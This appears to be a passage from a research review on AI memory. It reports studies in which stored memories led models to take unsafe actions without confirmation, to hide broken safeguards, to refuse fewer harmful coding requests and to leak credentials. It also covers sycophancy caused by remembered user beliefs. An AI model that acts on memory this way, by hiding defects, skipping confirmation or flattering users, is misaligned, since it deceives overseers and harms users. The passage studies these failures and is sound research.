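A model can make an error when it writes a memory or when it acts on one. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two by scope. The model makes an error in writing if the memory, as written, covers situations where the lesson of the original session doesn't apply, for example if "no need to check with me" about one file becomes "never ask for confirmation". It makes an error in acting if it applies the memory in a situation the memory doesn't cover. A transcript is the session itself, so it covers exactly the situations where the lesson applies, and any harm it causes must come from an error in acting.

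The table shows the percentage of trials in which each Claude model took an unsafe action in the 200 confirmation situations or hid a broken safeguard after ten repair sessions.

| Model | Unsafe action: no memory, transcript, note | Hidden defect: no memory, transcript, note |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5, 33, 80 | 11, 45, 78 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5, 17, 54 | 12, 9, 77 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8, 11, 39 | 3, 1, 82 |
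| Opus 4.8 | 1, 16, 16 | 5, 1, 41 |
| Fable 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 0, 0, 5 |

Errors in writing the notes were very common. A judge model rated 93% of the notes on confirmation as broader than the user's instruction. For hidden defects, notes caused nearly all the damage, and transcripts had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.6. Comparing notes with transcripts may overstate the role of writing errors, because a short rule in the prompt is also easier to notice than ten long transcripts. Fable 5's low figures for hidden defects are hard to interpret because a safety classifier stopped 39% of its sessions with notes and 91% of those with transcripts.

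Errors in acting matter too, since transcripts alone led Sonnet 4.6 to take unsafe actions in a third of the confirmation situations. Narrow wording gave little protection, as notes that the judge rated as fairly limited in scope led to unsafe actions in 79% of trials, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. GPT-5.6's unsafe actions still increased even though only 15% of its notes on confirmation stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models.

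*MemTrapBench* (2026) reports the same kind of error in problem-solving. One of its number puzzles has the solution 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24, which uses a factorial. A model found this solution without memory but failed when its memory held the rules of an earlier task.

*The Memory Trap* shows that these errors can happen, but it can't show how often in ordinary use. The sessions followed scripts, the researchers chose later tasks that the memory did not apply to, and the system always loaded the memory. A deployed system with thousands of notes might never retrieve the one about deleting a file when the user asks about a payment.

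### Refusals and caution as memory grows

Memory can also weaken refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it derived. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to treat its memories as reference material raised refusals only to 66.9%. The baseline had no memory, so part of the effect may come from the longer prompt rather than the content of the strategies.

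A second experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 conversations. Its answers to ten test questions remained safe until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. Each further refund that earns a high rating can strengthen this association by giving the agent another example of it.

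In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the increase in harm was more gradual. Office assistants with larger stores of routine correspondence leaked private information, used outdated facts and made unauthorised promises more often. On questions chosen because they had caused problems in a pilot, memory led to such violations in up to 30% to 50% of cases for systems that searched the whole store broadly, and mostly 10% to 20% for a system that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the increase, so their content mattered more than their order.

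Summaries also introduced errors. One assistant had stored two severance payments, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, as a general range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither message.

Memory can also make a model less cautious without giving it any false information. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations before tasks that risked exposing passwords or other credentials. Credential exposure increased in all seven combinations of model and software tested. They suggest that a large memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that frequent mentions of settings and services make sensitive data seem routine. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

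Even accurate memories about a user can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which truthful personal memories made a harmful request look legitimate. For example, a true note that the user is a chemist might make a request about a dangerous substance seem like part of their job. Attackers can also write harmful content into a memory.

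Memory can also make a model more cautious. *RedDebate* (2025) stored feedback on unsafe answers to make models safer and found that this did not cause a high refusal rate on harmless questions.

### Flattery from stored beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. It usually appears when the user states an opinion in the current request. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that, with memory, an opinion from an old conversation can influence a new task that calls for evidence or up-to-date information.

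Giving a model short notes extracted from a conversation, instead of the whole conversation, can make it more likely to give answers that follow a user's mistaken belief. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often it switched from the right answer to the one the user's belief implied. On moral questions with broad agreement about the answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation in view. With notes from three commercial memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On science questions, the rate was 1.1% with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with notes.

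The notes often included the user's claim but left out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate barely changed when the assistant was critical instead of supportive, going from 43.7% to 42.1%, but it fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the correction. Notes of a correct belief had an equally strong effect in the other direction, correcting the models' answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had originally got wrong.

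Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents decide what to save. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, answers in a later chat relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did. The agents may have been more likely to save claims that would have influenced them anyway, so the first comparison doesn't prove that saving caused the difference. In a test with one model, a strong instruction not to save reduced reliance on the claim to the level of runs with nothing saved, which is better evidence that saving has an effect.

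Newer models were less susceptible. In one framework, the overall failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. But even in the newer models, a saved note more than doubled the rate.

All these conversations were artificial. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) draws on two weeks of real use by 38 people, who made about 90 requests each. Five models answered personal-advice questions with and without a memory profile of the user. Profiles were associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

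Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when the prompt contained synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. Some of the effect of memory may therefore come simply from a long history in the prompt. A table inside the network adds no text to the prompt, so it would avoid this part.

A remembered preference can also make a model less honest by omission, even if the model doesn't agree with anything false. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences can lead models to leave out information the user needs for a decision, without telling the user. For example, a user who once asked for short answers may not realise that a later answer leaves out a serious risk.

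### Two changes in deployed models

Two cases from ChatGPT show how hard it can be to notice or interpret a change in behaviour. Both involved new versions of a model, so the weights themselves had changed.

#### GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

| Measure | March (%) | June (%) |
|---|---|---|
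| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Prime and composite numbers identified correctly | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Programming answers that passed the tests as written | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| The same answers after removing text that wasn't code | 52.0 | 70.0 |

The last two rows show why the study was easy to misread. The June version wrote better code but surrounded it with formatting marks, which broke any software that expected code alone.

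*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a widely read reply, argues that the study measured changed behaviour and gave no evidence of lost ability. The maths test in the study's first version used only prime numbers. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was really checking whether a number was prime.

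The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study, which includes composite numbers, and the March version still did much better. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reply, which used only composites with no factor below 30. The revised study drew its composites at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2 or 3, so the March version could have recognised many of them without being able to test a difficult number. The June version also did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

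#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

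The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly, so the case doesn't show that memory caused the problem.

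OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A model with a writable memory could pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because each write may look harmless even when the combined effect does not.

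### Few safety tests of memory inside the network

Developers of models with writable memory inside the network have mainly tested recall, prediction and general abilities such as maths and programming. No published study appears to measure how refusals, caution or sycophancy change as this memory accumulates writes. Wu's drift measures don't test for these changes.

The nearest comparison is training the weights directly. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and all of the models became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden failure of the customer-service agent. This suggests that apparently harmless updates inside a network can weaken safety too. However, training could change weights throughout the model, whereas a table write changes only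 a few rows.

Accumulated memory can reduce a model's refusals even when the backbone is frozen. The coding agent's refusals fell by nearly half, although its text memory left the weights unchanged. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied selected weights from models trained to refuse harmful requests into counterparts without that training, and found that refusal depends largely on the feed-forward weights in the middle layers. Writing to a separate table also leaves those weights unchanged, but that may not be enough to preserve refusals.

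### What should carry over to memory tables

Overgeneralisation should carry over, though its form will depend on the addressing. A written row applies wherever the model reads it, and in a hashed table that depends only on the wording of the text. Suppose a writer stored a user's impatience with questions in the rows for "go ahead". The model would read those rows whenever the phrase appeared, whether the user wanted to delete a scratch file or release a payment. A gate could weaken the effect for the payment, but only if it had learned to during training. If the user requested the payment in different words, the model might not read the rows at all.

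A hashed write can also affect texts with unrelated meanings, as happened with the shared formatting rows in Wu's experiments. Learned keys and dense matrices match by meaning, so they should behave more like text memories. For example, permission to delete a file and a request to make a payment may produce similar queries because both are about acting for the user.

Training could pass a teacher's errors in using the history on to a model with memory. MemTensor trains MemT to match the answers of a teacher given the full history. If the teacher overgeneralises from that history, as Sonnet 4.6 did from transcripts, MemT will learn to do the same. More accurate recall wouldn't solve this, because a transcript is already a complete record. The developers would need training examples in which the right answer ignores an irrelevant part of the history.

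Self-reinforcement requires the model's behaviour to affect what it later stores. This happens with a table if the system writes the model's answers or users' reactions to them into it. Wu's method leaves out the model's answers by default, but a user's next message still depends on them. The delta writer's feedback loop could strengthen self-reinforcement. Decay could weaken an old lesson unless repetition renews it.

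An explicit instruction may lose its force when it is stored in a table. Language models have been trained extensively to follow sentences in the prompt, such as a note reading "just proceed", but a table row only adds a vector to the computation. The full-size Delta N-gram couldn't answer questions about a stored conversation, so it may also be too weak to store a rule about when to ask for permission. This limitation may not last, since MemT already does about as well on average as systems that retrieve text.

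Several remedies for text memories have no direct equivalent in a table. A person can correct a note or add "for this task only", and Mao and colleagues found that editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. People can't read a table row as a sentence, so they can't see whether a write included such a condition. A prompt can tell the model to treat certain passages as reference material, but it can't point to the part of a running vector that came from memory.

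Reading the notes can also miss problems, since even notes that looked narrow often led to unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any remedy by checking the model's behaviour as well as the text of its notes. For a memory table, checking behaviour is the more practical option.

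## Can the behaviour of a model that keeps writing be predicted?

A check of a model's behaviour applies only to the memory state the model had during the check. To predict its later answers, we need to know whether the memory stays within limits, whether the same history always produces the same state, and whether we can tell from a known change in the state which answers will change. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

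### A bounded memory can settle in different places

Some methods of updating a model don't keep its weights within limits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied editors that write facts into a feed-forward weight matrix one after another. These editors compute each new value using the current model, so larger weights lead to larger values, and writing those values makes the weights larger still. The matrix's norm grew roughly exponentially with the number of edits, until editing failed and the model lost general abilities. Rescaling every value to a fixed length broke this loop and raised average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%.

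Delta N-gram avoids such growth because its write rule averages, so a row's patch can't exceed the largest target written to it. But a limit on size doesn't determine where within that limit the row ends up. Wu shows this with a constructed example in which a row holds a single number, d. Every block of text contains two conflicting events, one with target +1 and one with target −1. Their gates are σ(4d) and σ(−4d), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, so the gate is larger for the target that agrees with what the row already holds. The two gates always sum to 1, and the write rule becomes

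d ← ½d + ½[σ(4d) − σ(−4d)] = ½d + ½ tanh(2d)

The row stops changing when d = tanh(2d), which happens at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. At 0 the two events cancel, but this balance is unstable because each write multiplies a small deviation by about 1.5. Given the same balanced evidence, a row that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.92 after ten writes, and one that starts at −0.1 reaches −0.92.

The row therefore settles on the sign of whichever event comes first. If the first block contains only the +1 event, the row moves from 0 to 0.5, and balanced evidence then takes it towards 0.957. At that point, a block with only the −1 event has a gate of 0.02 and lowers the row to 0.916. Making the row negative would take nine consecutive blocks like this, whereas one would have been enough when the row was empty.

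The targets in this example never change, so the lock-in comes from the gate alone. It could therefore also affect the plain writer, whose gate reads the row's old content. The example is not a measurement of a trained gate. Wu considers revised facts most at risk, since their old and new values compete for the same row.

### Feedback through the memory

The delta writer, which reads its current memory as it processes new text, adds a second way for old content to influence new writes, because its targets depend on the memory too. Suppose that an error ε in a row changes the next target by με. For a single event with a fixed gate β, the error after the write is

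(1 − β + βμ) ε

With the plain writer, μ is 0, so a gate of 0.25 shrinks the error to 75% of its size. With the same gate, the error shrinks to 87.5% when μ = 0.5 and grows to 125% when μ = 2. Feedback can also help, since a moderately negative μ corrects errors faster than no feedback.

In the real model, thousands of rows influence one another through 48 layers, so no simple formula gives the result. Wu instead made pairs of memories that differed by a hundred-millionth to a hundredth of their size, and wrote the same text to both. When the writer read its own memory, the difference reached 1.7% to 5.3% within two to four writes and stayed there for up to 15 writes. This level did not depend on the initial difference. When the writer processed text without the memory, an initial difference of 0.1% shrank to about 89% of its original size.

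The plateau had little effect on predictions. After the memory had changed by 1%, the average NLL moved by at most about 0.004 nats per token, which was within the numerical noise from reading the memory. But an average over long texts can hide a few changed answers, and a deployed memory would receive far more than 15 writes. The chain of 35,000 writes is better evidence of stability, because the delta writer's accuracy and drift stayed close to the plain writer's and showed no runaway self-reinforcement.

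### Why identical runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together in a batch, and GPU software chooses the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers when other users' requests change the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies varying server load as the main reason that nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers.

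Such differences usually leave the next word unchanged. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that when two words are almost equally probable, the differences can change which one the model picks, and that the rest of the text may then diverge.

Expert routing can amplify a tiny difference inside the network. In each block, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next runs the ten experts with the highest scores out of 512. Suppose a smaller block runs the two highest-scoring of three experts, whose scores are 3, 2.001 and 2. The first gets about 73% of the weight and the second 27%. If the third score rises by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second and gets its 27%. If the second expert's output is 1 and the third's is −1, the block's output falls by about 0.54.

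Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyse these jumps mathematically in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. They prove that an input undergoing continual random changes will eventually cross a boundary where the selection changes, almost surely one where just two experts swap. How soon this happens depends on the routing margin, which *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines as the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. A small error that is harmless for a token with a large margin can switch experts for a token with a small one.

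Routing could explain why the plateau doesn't depend on the initial difference, since the size of a jump doesn't depend on how small a change triggered it. Wu has not confirmed this by repeating the test with the choice of experts held fixed. Tran Huu and colleagues also propose removing the jumps by blending experts that are nearly tied, and applying this method to the delta writer would be another test of the explanation.

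A model that writes to persistent memory can store the effect of a rounding difference and carry it into later conversations, whereas without such memory the effect ends with the conversation. When Wu gave two hardware systems the same 35,000 examples, both wrote to the same rows the same number of times, but the contents differed by 6.3% with the plain writer and 4.2% with the delta writer.

The plain writer has no feedback from memory to targets, yet its two states differed more, so feedback is probably not the main cause of the gap between the hardware systems. Even without feedback, the writer depends on vectors that the backbone computes, and batching the same texts differently changed the writer's inputs by a median of 7.6%.

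Special software can make results independent of the batch, but according to *DiFR* (2025), the results are identical only while the model, software and device type stay the same. To rebuild a memory state exactly, an operator would therefore need both the original text and a record of the system that wrote the state. Rebuilding it on a newer GPU may give a slightly different state.

### Does the order of updates matter?

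Even with exact arithmetic, applying the same updates in a different order can produce a different state. If each write moves a row halfway to its target, targets of 4 and then −2 return an empty row to 0, as in the capping example, but the reverse order leaves it at 1.5. The latest write has the most influence here, whereas the first had the most in the lock-in example. Which of these effects is stronger in a trained memory depends on what the gate has learned.

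In Delta N-gram without decay, swapping two consecutive documents that share no rows has no effect. If they share one row, swapping them can change only that row in the plain writer's final state, but it can also change other rows in the delta writer's, because the shared row influences how the model processes the rest of the second document.

For updates by gradient descent, the effect of order has a simple formula. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for two sets of data at the original weights θ, and let the matrices H_A and H_B describe how those gradients change as the weights move. A step of size η on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. The gradient for B at the new position is then approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking both steps gives

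A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The two results differ by η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) used this difference to tell which of two trained models had seen which order, and was right in 92% of cases across four language models, against 50% by chance. In Sweeney's earlier work, the formula predicted which order would give the lower loss in 82% to 92% of cases. These results cover very few plain gradient steps, and the trace of the order fades with further training. Optimizers such as AdamW make the effect larger because they carry information over from earlier steps.

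Liu and colleagues tested the effect of edit order over a much longer sequence. They sorted 4,000 factual edits by difficulty, measured as the size of the change each edit required in the original model. The table shows the overall editing score with an editor called AlphaEdit.

| Order | After 1,500 edits | After 4,000 edits | After 1,500, with rescaling | After 4,000, with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
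| Original | 81.8 | 52.9 | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| Easy edits first | 82.8 | 50.3 | 84.9 | 82.0 |
| Hard edits first | 54.7 | 50.8 | 87.7 | 83.8 |

The 28-point gap after 1,500 edits may not be due to order alone, because the three runs had made different edits by then. The run that started with hard edits had made only hard ones. After all 4,000 edits, when every run had made the same ones, the scores were within three points of one another, with or without rescaling. Order therefore seems to have affected how soon the editor failed more than its final score. These experiments edited ordinary weights, and no comparable test of order exists for Delta N-gram.

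### When an answer flips

Suppose now that we know exactly how an update has moved the model's internal vectors. The last step of the computation turns the final vector h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Token y has a fixed vector u_y and a constant b_y, and its score is u_y·h + b_y. When the model always picks the token with the highest score, y beats a competitor c as long as its lead, or margin, is positive:

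m = (u_y − u_c)·h + b_y − b_c

If memory writes move h by e while the output layer stays fixed, the new margin is

m′ = m + (u_y − u_c)·e

Wu calls this the margin identity, and it is exact for drift of any size. The competitor overtakes y when drift along the direction u_y − u_c cancels all of y's original lead. Drift perpendicular to that direction does not affect the choice between the two tokens.

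Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "Tuesday" with the vector (3, 2) and "Monday" with the vector (0, −2), and both constants are zero. For h = (2, −1), the scores are 4 and 2, so the model outputs "Tuesday" with a margin of 2. A change to h affects this margin only through its component along the difference between the token vectors, (3, 4).

| Drift e | Length of e relative to h | Score of "Tuesday" | Score of "Monday" | Margin |
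|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, −3) | 224% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | 22% | 2.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 |

The larger drift does not change the answer because it is at right angles to (3, 4), while the smaller one points in the opposite direction to (3, 4) and flips the answer.

A real vocabulary has many thousands of competitors, each with its own direction. Dividing each margin by the length of u_y − u_c gives the shortest distance that h would have to move for that competitor's score to equal the top score. The smallest of these distances is a safe radius, since no drift shorter than that can change the token. The nearest competitor may not be the one with the second-highest score. To guarantee that a longer answer stays the same, the drift at each token must be shorter than that token's safe radius, including at the token that ends the answer.

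### From explanation to forecast

Wu found that forgetting tends to increase with learned-task drift. Across six tasks and three training methods, the rank correlation between this drift and the rise in NLL was 0.85 on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 0.71 on Llama-3-8B. A value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked all 18 cases in the same order. Ranking the methods by general-input drift, which was lowest for table training, did not match their ranking by forgetting.

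Such a correlation is plausible, because the final vectors have to move for the answers to change. Wu proves that the average change in NLL can't exceed a constant times the drift on the same task, but this only sets a maximum, and the example above shows how much the change depends on the direction of the drift. The 18 cases also come from one training run per method and one order of tasks. Drift in earlier layers is even harder to interpret. With Delta N-gram, drift on four of the six earlier tasks exceeded 180% at layer 9, while the average drift just before the output layer was 17.9%.

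Knowing that one token has flipped may not be enough to predict behaviour either. Wu compared models before and after the seven tasks on the first token of reference maths solutions. The original model ranked that token first for ten problems. Another token overtook it in four of them after table training, nine after shared LoRA and all ten after merged LoRA. Yet the model with merged LoRA solved the most maths problems, which is possible because a solution can begin with a different word and still be right.

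The main obstacle to forecasting is that the margin identity requires the drift e. Measuring e means running the updated model on the input, which already gives the answer. A forecast would have to derive e from text the model has not yet received, by tracing that text's effect through a learned writer and a large network. The identity can explain why an answer changed, and the original margin shows which answers are fragile, but neither shows the direction of future drift.

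Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to forecast forgetting during LoRA fine-tuning when they knew the new training data in advance. They changed the weights slightly in several directions and measured how the margin of each known fact responded. The resulting first-order model predicted the effects of other small weight changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered forecasts of forgetting failed. In the smallest language model tested, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any on which they had checked the predictions.

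One method can still give guarantees for some facts. It compares a fact's distance from being forgotten with how much the fact's sensitivity to the weights changes during training. If the distance is larger, the method can calculate an upper limit on the probability of forgetting. These limits held in all 112 conditions tested, while a simpler version that ignored changes in sensitivity failed in 14. The method needs a trial run on the actual data, and the resources it needs grow with the square of the length of training, so it would be hard to apply to a memory that never stops receiving new text.

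A model's behaviour can also change quickly while its internal representations drift slowly, so the speed of drift can mislead. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer training.

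Extrapolating from past performance isn't reliable either. In *The Past Is Prologue*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied models that revise a text memory, stored outside the network, after each task. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose and fell from one saved memory to the next. When an update departs from the recent trend, their system tries the old and new memories on a small set of tasks and keeps the better one, rather than forecasting the update's effect. This raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 4.6 points.

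### What can be promised

With a hashed memory table, an input that never reads a changed row gives exactly the same output as before. This is the strongest guarantee available. The memory layer adds the same vector as before at each position, and all later blocks have the same weights, so every internal vector and every score stays the same. Wu notes that the condition must hold for the current token and every token before it, because attention can carry a change forward from any earlier token. The guarantee also assumes identical arithmetic, and it holds during generation only while the new tokens also avoid changed rows.

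Few long prompts may avoid every changed row. In Wu's experiment with gradient updates, training on the seven tasks changed 666,747 rows, or 0.21% of the table. A prompt that shares no phrase with the training text can reach a changed row only through a hash collision. If collisions are random, each lookup has a 0.21% chance of hitting a changed row. A 20-token prompt makes 320 lookups and has about a 51% chance of avoiding all the changed rows. For a 200-token prompt, the chance is about 0.1%. One collision affects only one of the 16 rows that a token reads, so its effect may be tiny, but the output is no longer guaranteed to be identical to what it was before the updates.

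Shared formatting is a more serious problem because every prompt in a chat system contains it. When Wu stored dialogues, the 16 rows that the model reads just before an answer did not change, because the dialogue text contained no chat formatting. The examples from the seven tasks did contain it, and Wu found that storing them had changed those 16 rows. As a result, none of the 448 prompts used to test recall of those examples had the guarantee.

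An operator could therefore make the promise cover more inputs by freezing the formatting rows or by leaving formatting out of the stored text. Storing each change under its exact n-gram, as *EngramEdit* does, would remove the accidental collisions. Memories with learned keys are harder to cover, since the tokens alone don't determine which rows an input reads. Every read from a dense matrix such as MemT's uses all of it, so a write can affect any input.

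## How can a model be tested if it changes after the test?

A test covers only one memory state, so a service that keeps a separate memory for each user runs many states that no one has tested. If the service has a million users and updates each user's memory ten times a day, it produces ten million new states a day, none of which existed when the developers ran their tests.

Some services already keep a separate text memory for each user. ChatGPT writes a summary of what it remembers about each user and updates it automatically, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that test such systems over a whole sequence of updates. The benchmarks described here all use text memories and leave the model's weights fixed, but most of their methods would also work for a memory table.

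### How an average can hide forgetting

The scores below are invented. Two assistants learn three skills one after another, and a tester measures each skill just after the assistant learns it and again at the end.

| Skill (invented scores, %) | Assistant A, just after learning | Assistant A, at the end | Assistant B, just after learning | Assistant B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, learned first | 70 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
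| Invoices, learned second | 70 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Scheduling, learned third | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

B has lost more than half of its ability to process refunds, but the final averages are equal, and a tester who scored each skill only when it was new would prefer B. To detect the loss, the tester has to retest old skills and compare each score with the earlier one for the same skill.

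Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, did this for eight configurations of text memory, using two models and six sets of tasks. Let A(τ, s) be 1 if the model correctly answers the question from step τ using the memory state at step s, and 0 if it doesn't. After t further updates, they calculate

backward transfer = average of [ A(τ, τ+t) − A(τ, τ) ]

forgetting = average of [ max A(τ, s) − A(τ, τ+t) ], for s from τ to τ+t

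Suppose a model answers a question incorrectly before any updates, correctly after five updates, and incorrectly again after ten. Backward transfer over the ten updates is 0, because the first and last answers are both wrong. Forgetting is 1, because the model could answer the question after five updates but not after ten.

Forgetting generally increased with the number of later updates. Backward transfer was often positive over short periods but didn't grow steadily over longer ones. Even when the system had just stored a question and feedback on its answer, its accuracy on that question often rose by less than 5 percentage points.

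Gains during the sequence also did not carry over to new questions. On APIBench, which tests whether a model can write correct calls to software libraries, a graph-based memory raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy during the sequence from 64.5% to 80.8%. On unseen questions of the same kind, the model scored 67.5% with the final memory and 67.8% without any. It did better on unseen questions with some memory states from the middle of a sequence than with the final one.

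The forgetting measure compares the latest answer with the best earlier one, so it can show forgetting when nothing has been forgotten. If a model has an even chance of getting a borderline question right, whatever its memory holds, average forgetting would be 25% with two tests and 47% with five. Some of the rise over longer periods could therefore be noise. Repeating the tests with an unchanged memory would show how much.

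Changes in task difficulty can mislead in a similar way. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a model's running accuracy with one memory fell from a peak of 100% to 51.4%. The same model without memory finished at 52.9%, so the drop may reflect harder later tasks rather than damage.

### Comparing a system with itself

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, remove the effect of difficulty by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated state and once starting afresh each time. They then calculate what share of the possible improvement the state achieved:

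gain = (score with state − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without its state and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six domains, including software engineering, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks. Within each domain, the problems share a hidden structure that the model can't have learned in training. In one domain, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

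Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach beats dedicated memory systems, although the results are closer for some models. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from its full history and 20.2% from the memory system Mem0, but only 7.8% from keeping its own notes.

They also measured the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment, before any new feedback, separately from the gain on later problems. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain on that first problem. It learned each version of the environment from repeated exposure and carried little over to the next. An operator who tested it only after it had adapted to a version would miss this. However, the sequences contain only tens of problems, and none of the tested systems had writable memory inside the network.

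The choice of tasks also affects what a test can detect. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences with sequences built so that later tasks reuse evidence, partial solutions or procedures from earlier ones. The ordinary sequences barely distinguished between memory designs, while the reuse sequences showed more clearly which designs learned. But ordinary sequences and unseen tasks sometimes revealed that memory had made the model worse. A test suite therefore needs both kinds of sequence, since a memory can be good at reusing old solutions and still apply them where they don't belong.

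Results for one model may not hold for another. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Agents scored higher with memory than without it in every case. But adding a separate memory system to the agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, and no system was best for every model.

### Keeping facts and revising them

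*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 memory methods and found that they retained information better than they revised it. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy with the text directly in its context and with three of these methods.

| Memory | Questions about long chat histories (%) | Latest version of one fact (%) | Questions combining several revised facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
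| Text in the context | 32.3 | 65 | 10 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 50.3 | 54 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 52.0 | 49 | 7 |
| A-MEM | 51.0 | 35 | 5 |

All three memories helped the model find old information but made it less likely to give the latest version of a fact. A benchmark of recall alone would have shown only the improvement.

A test can also separate outdated answers from other wrong answers. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues wrote 234 conversations in which facts and decisions change, and prepared a list of plausible answers to each final question. The tester uses this list, which the model doesn't see, to sort the model's answers into current, outdated and other. Some changes affect the answer indirectly. For example, if a project needs five outside annotators because of the size of its staff, and the staff then grows, the model has to recalculate how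 many outside annotators the project needs.

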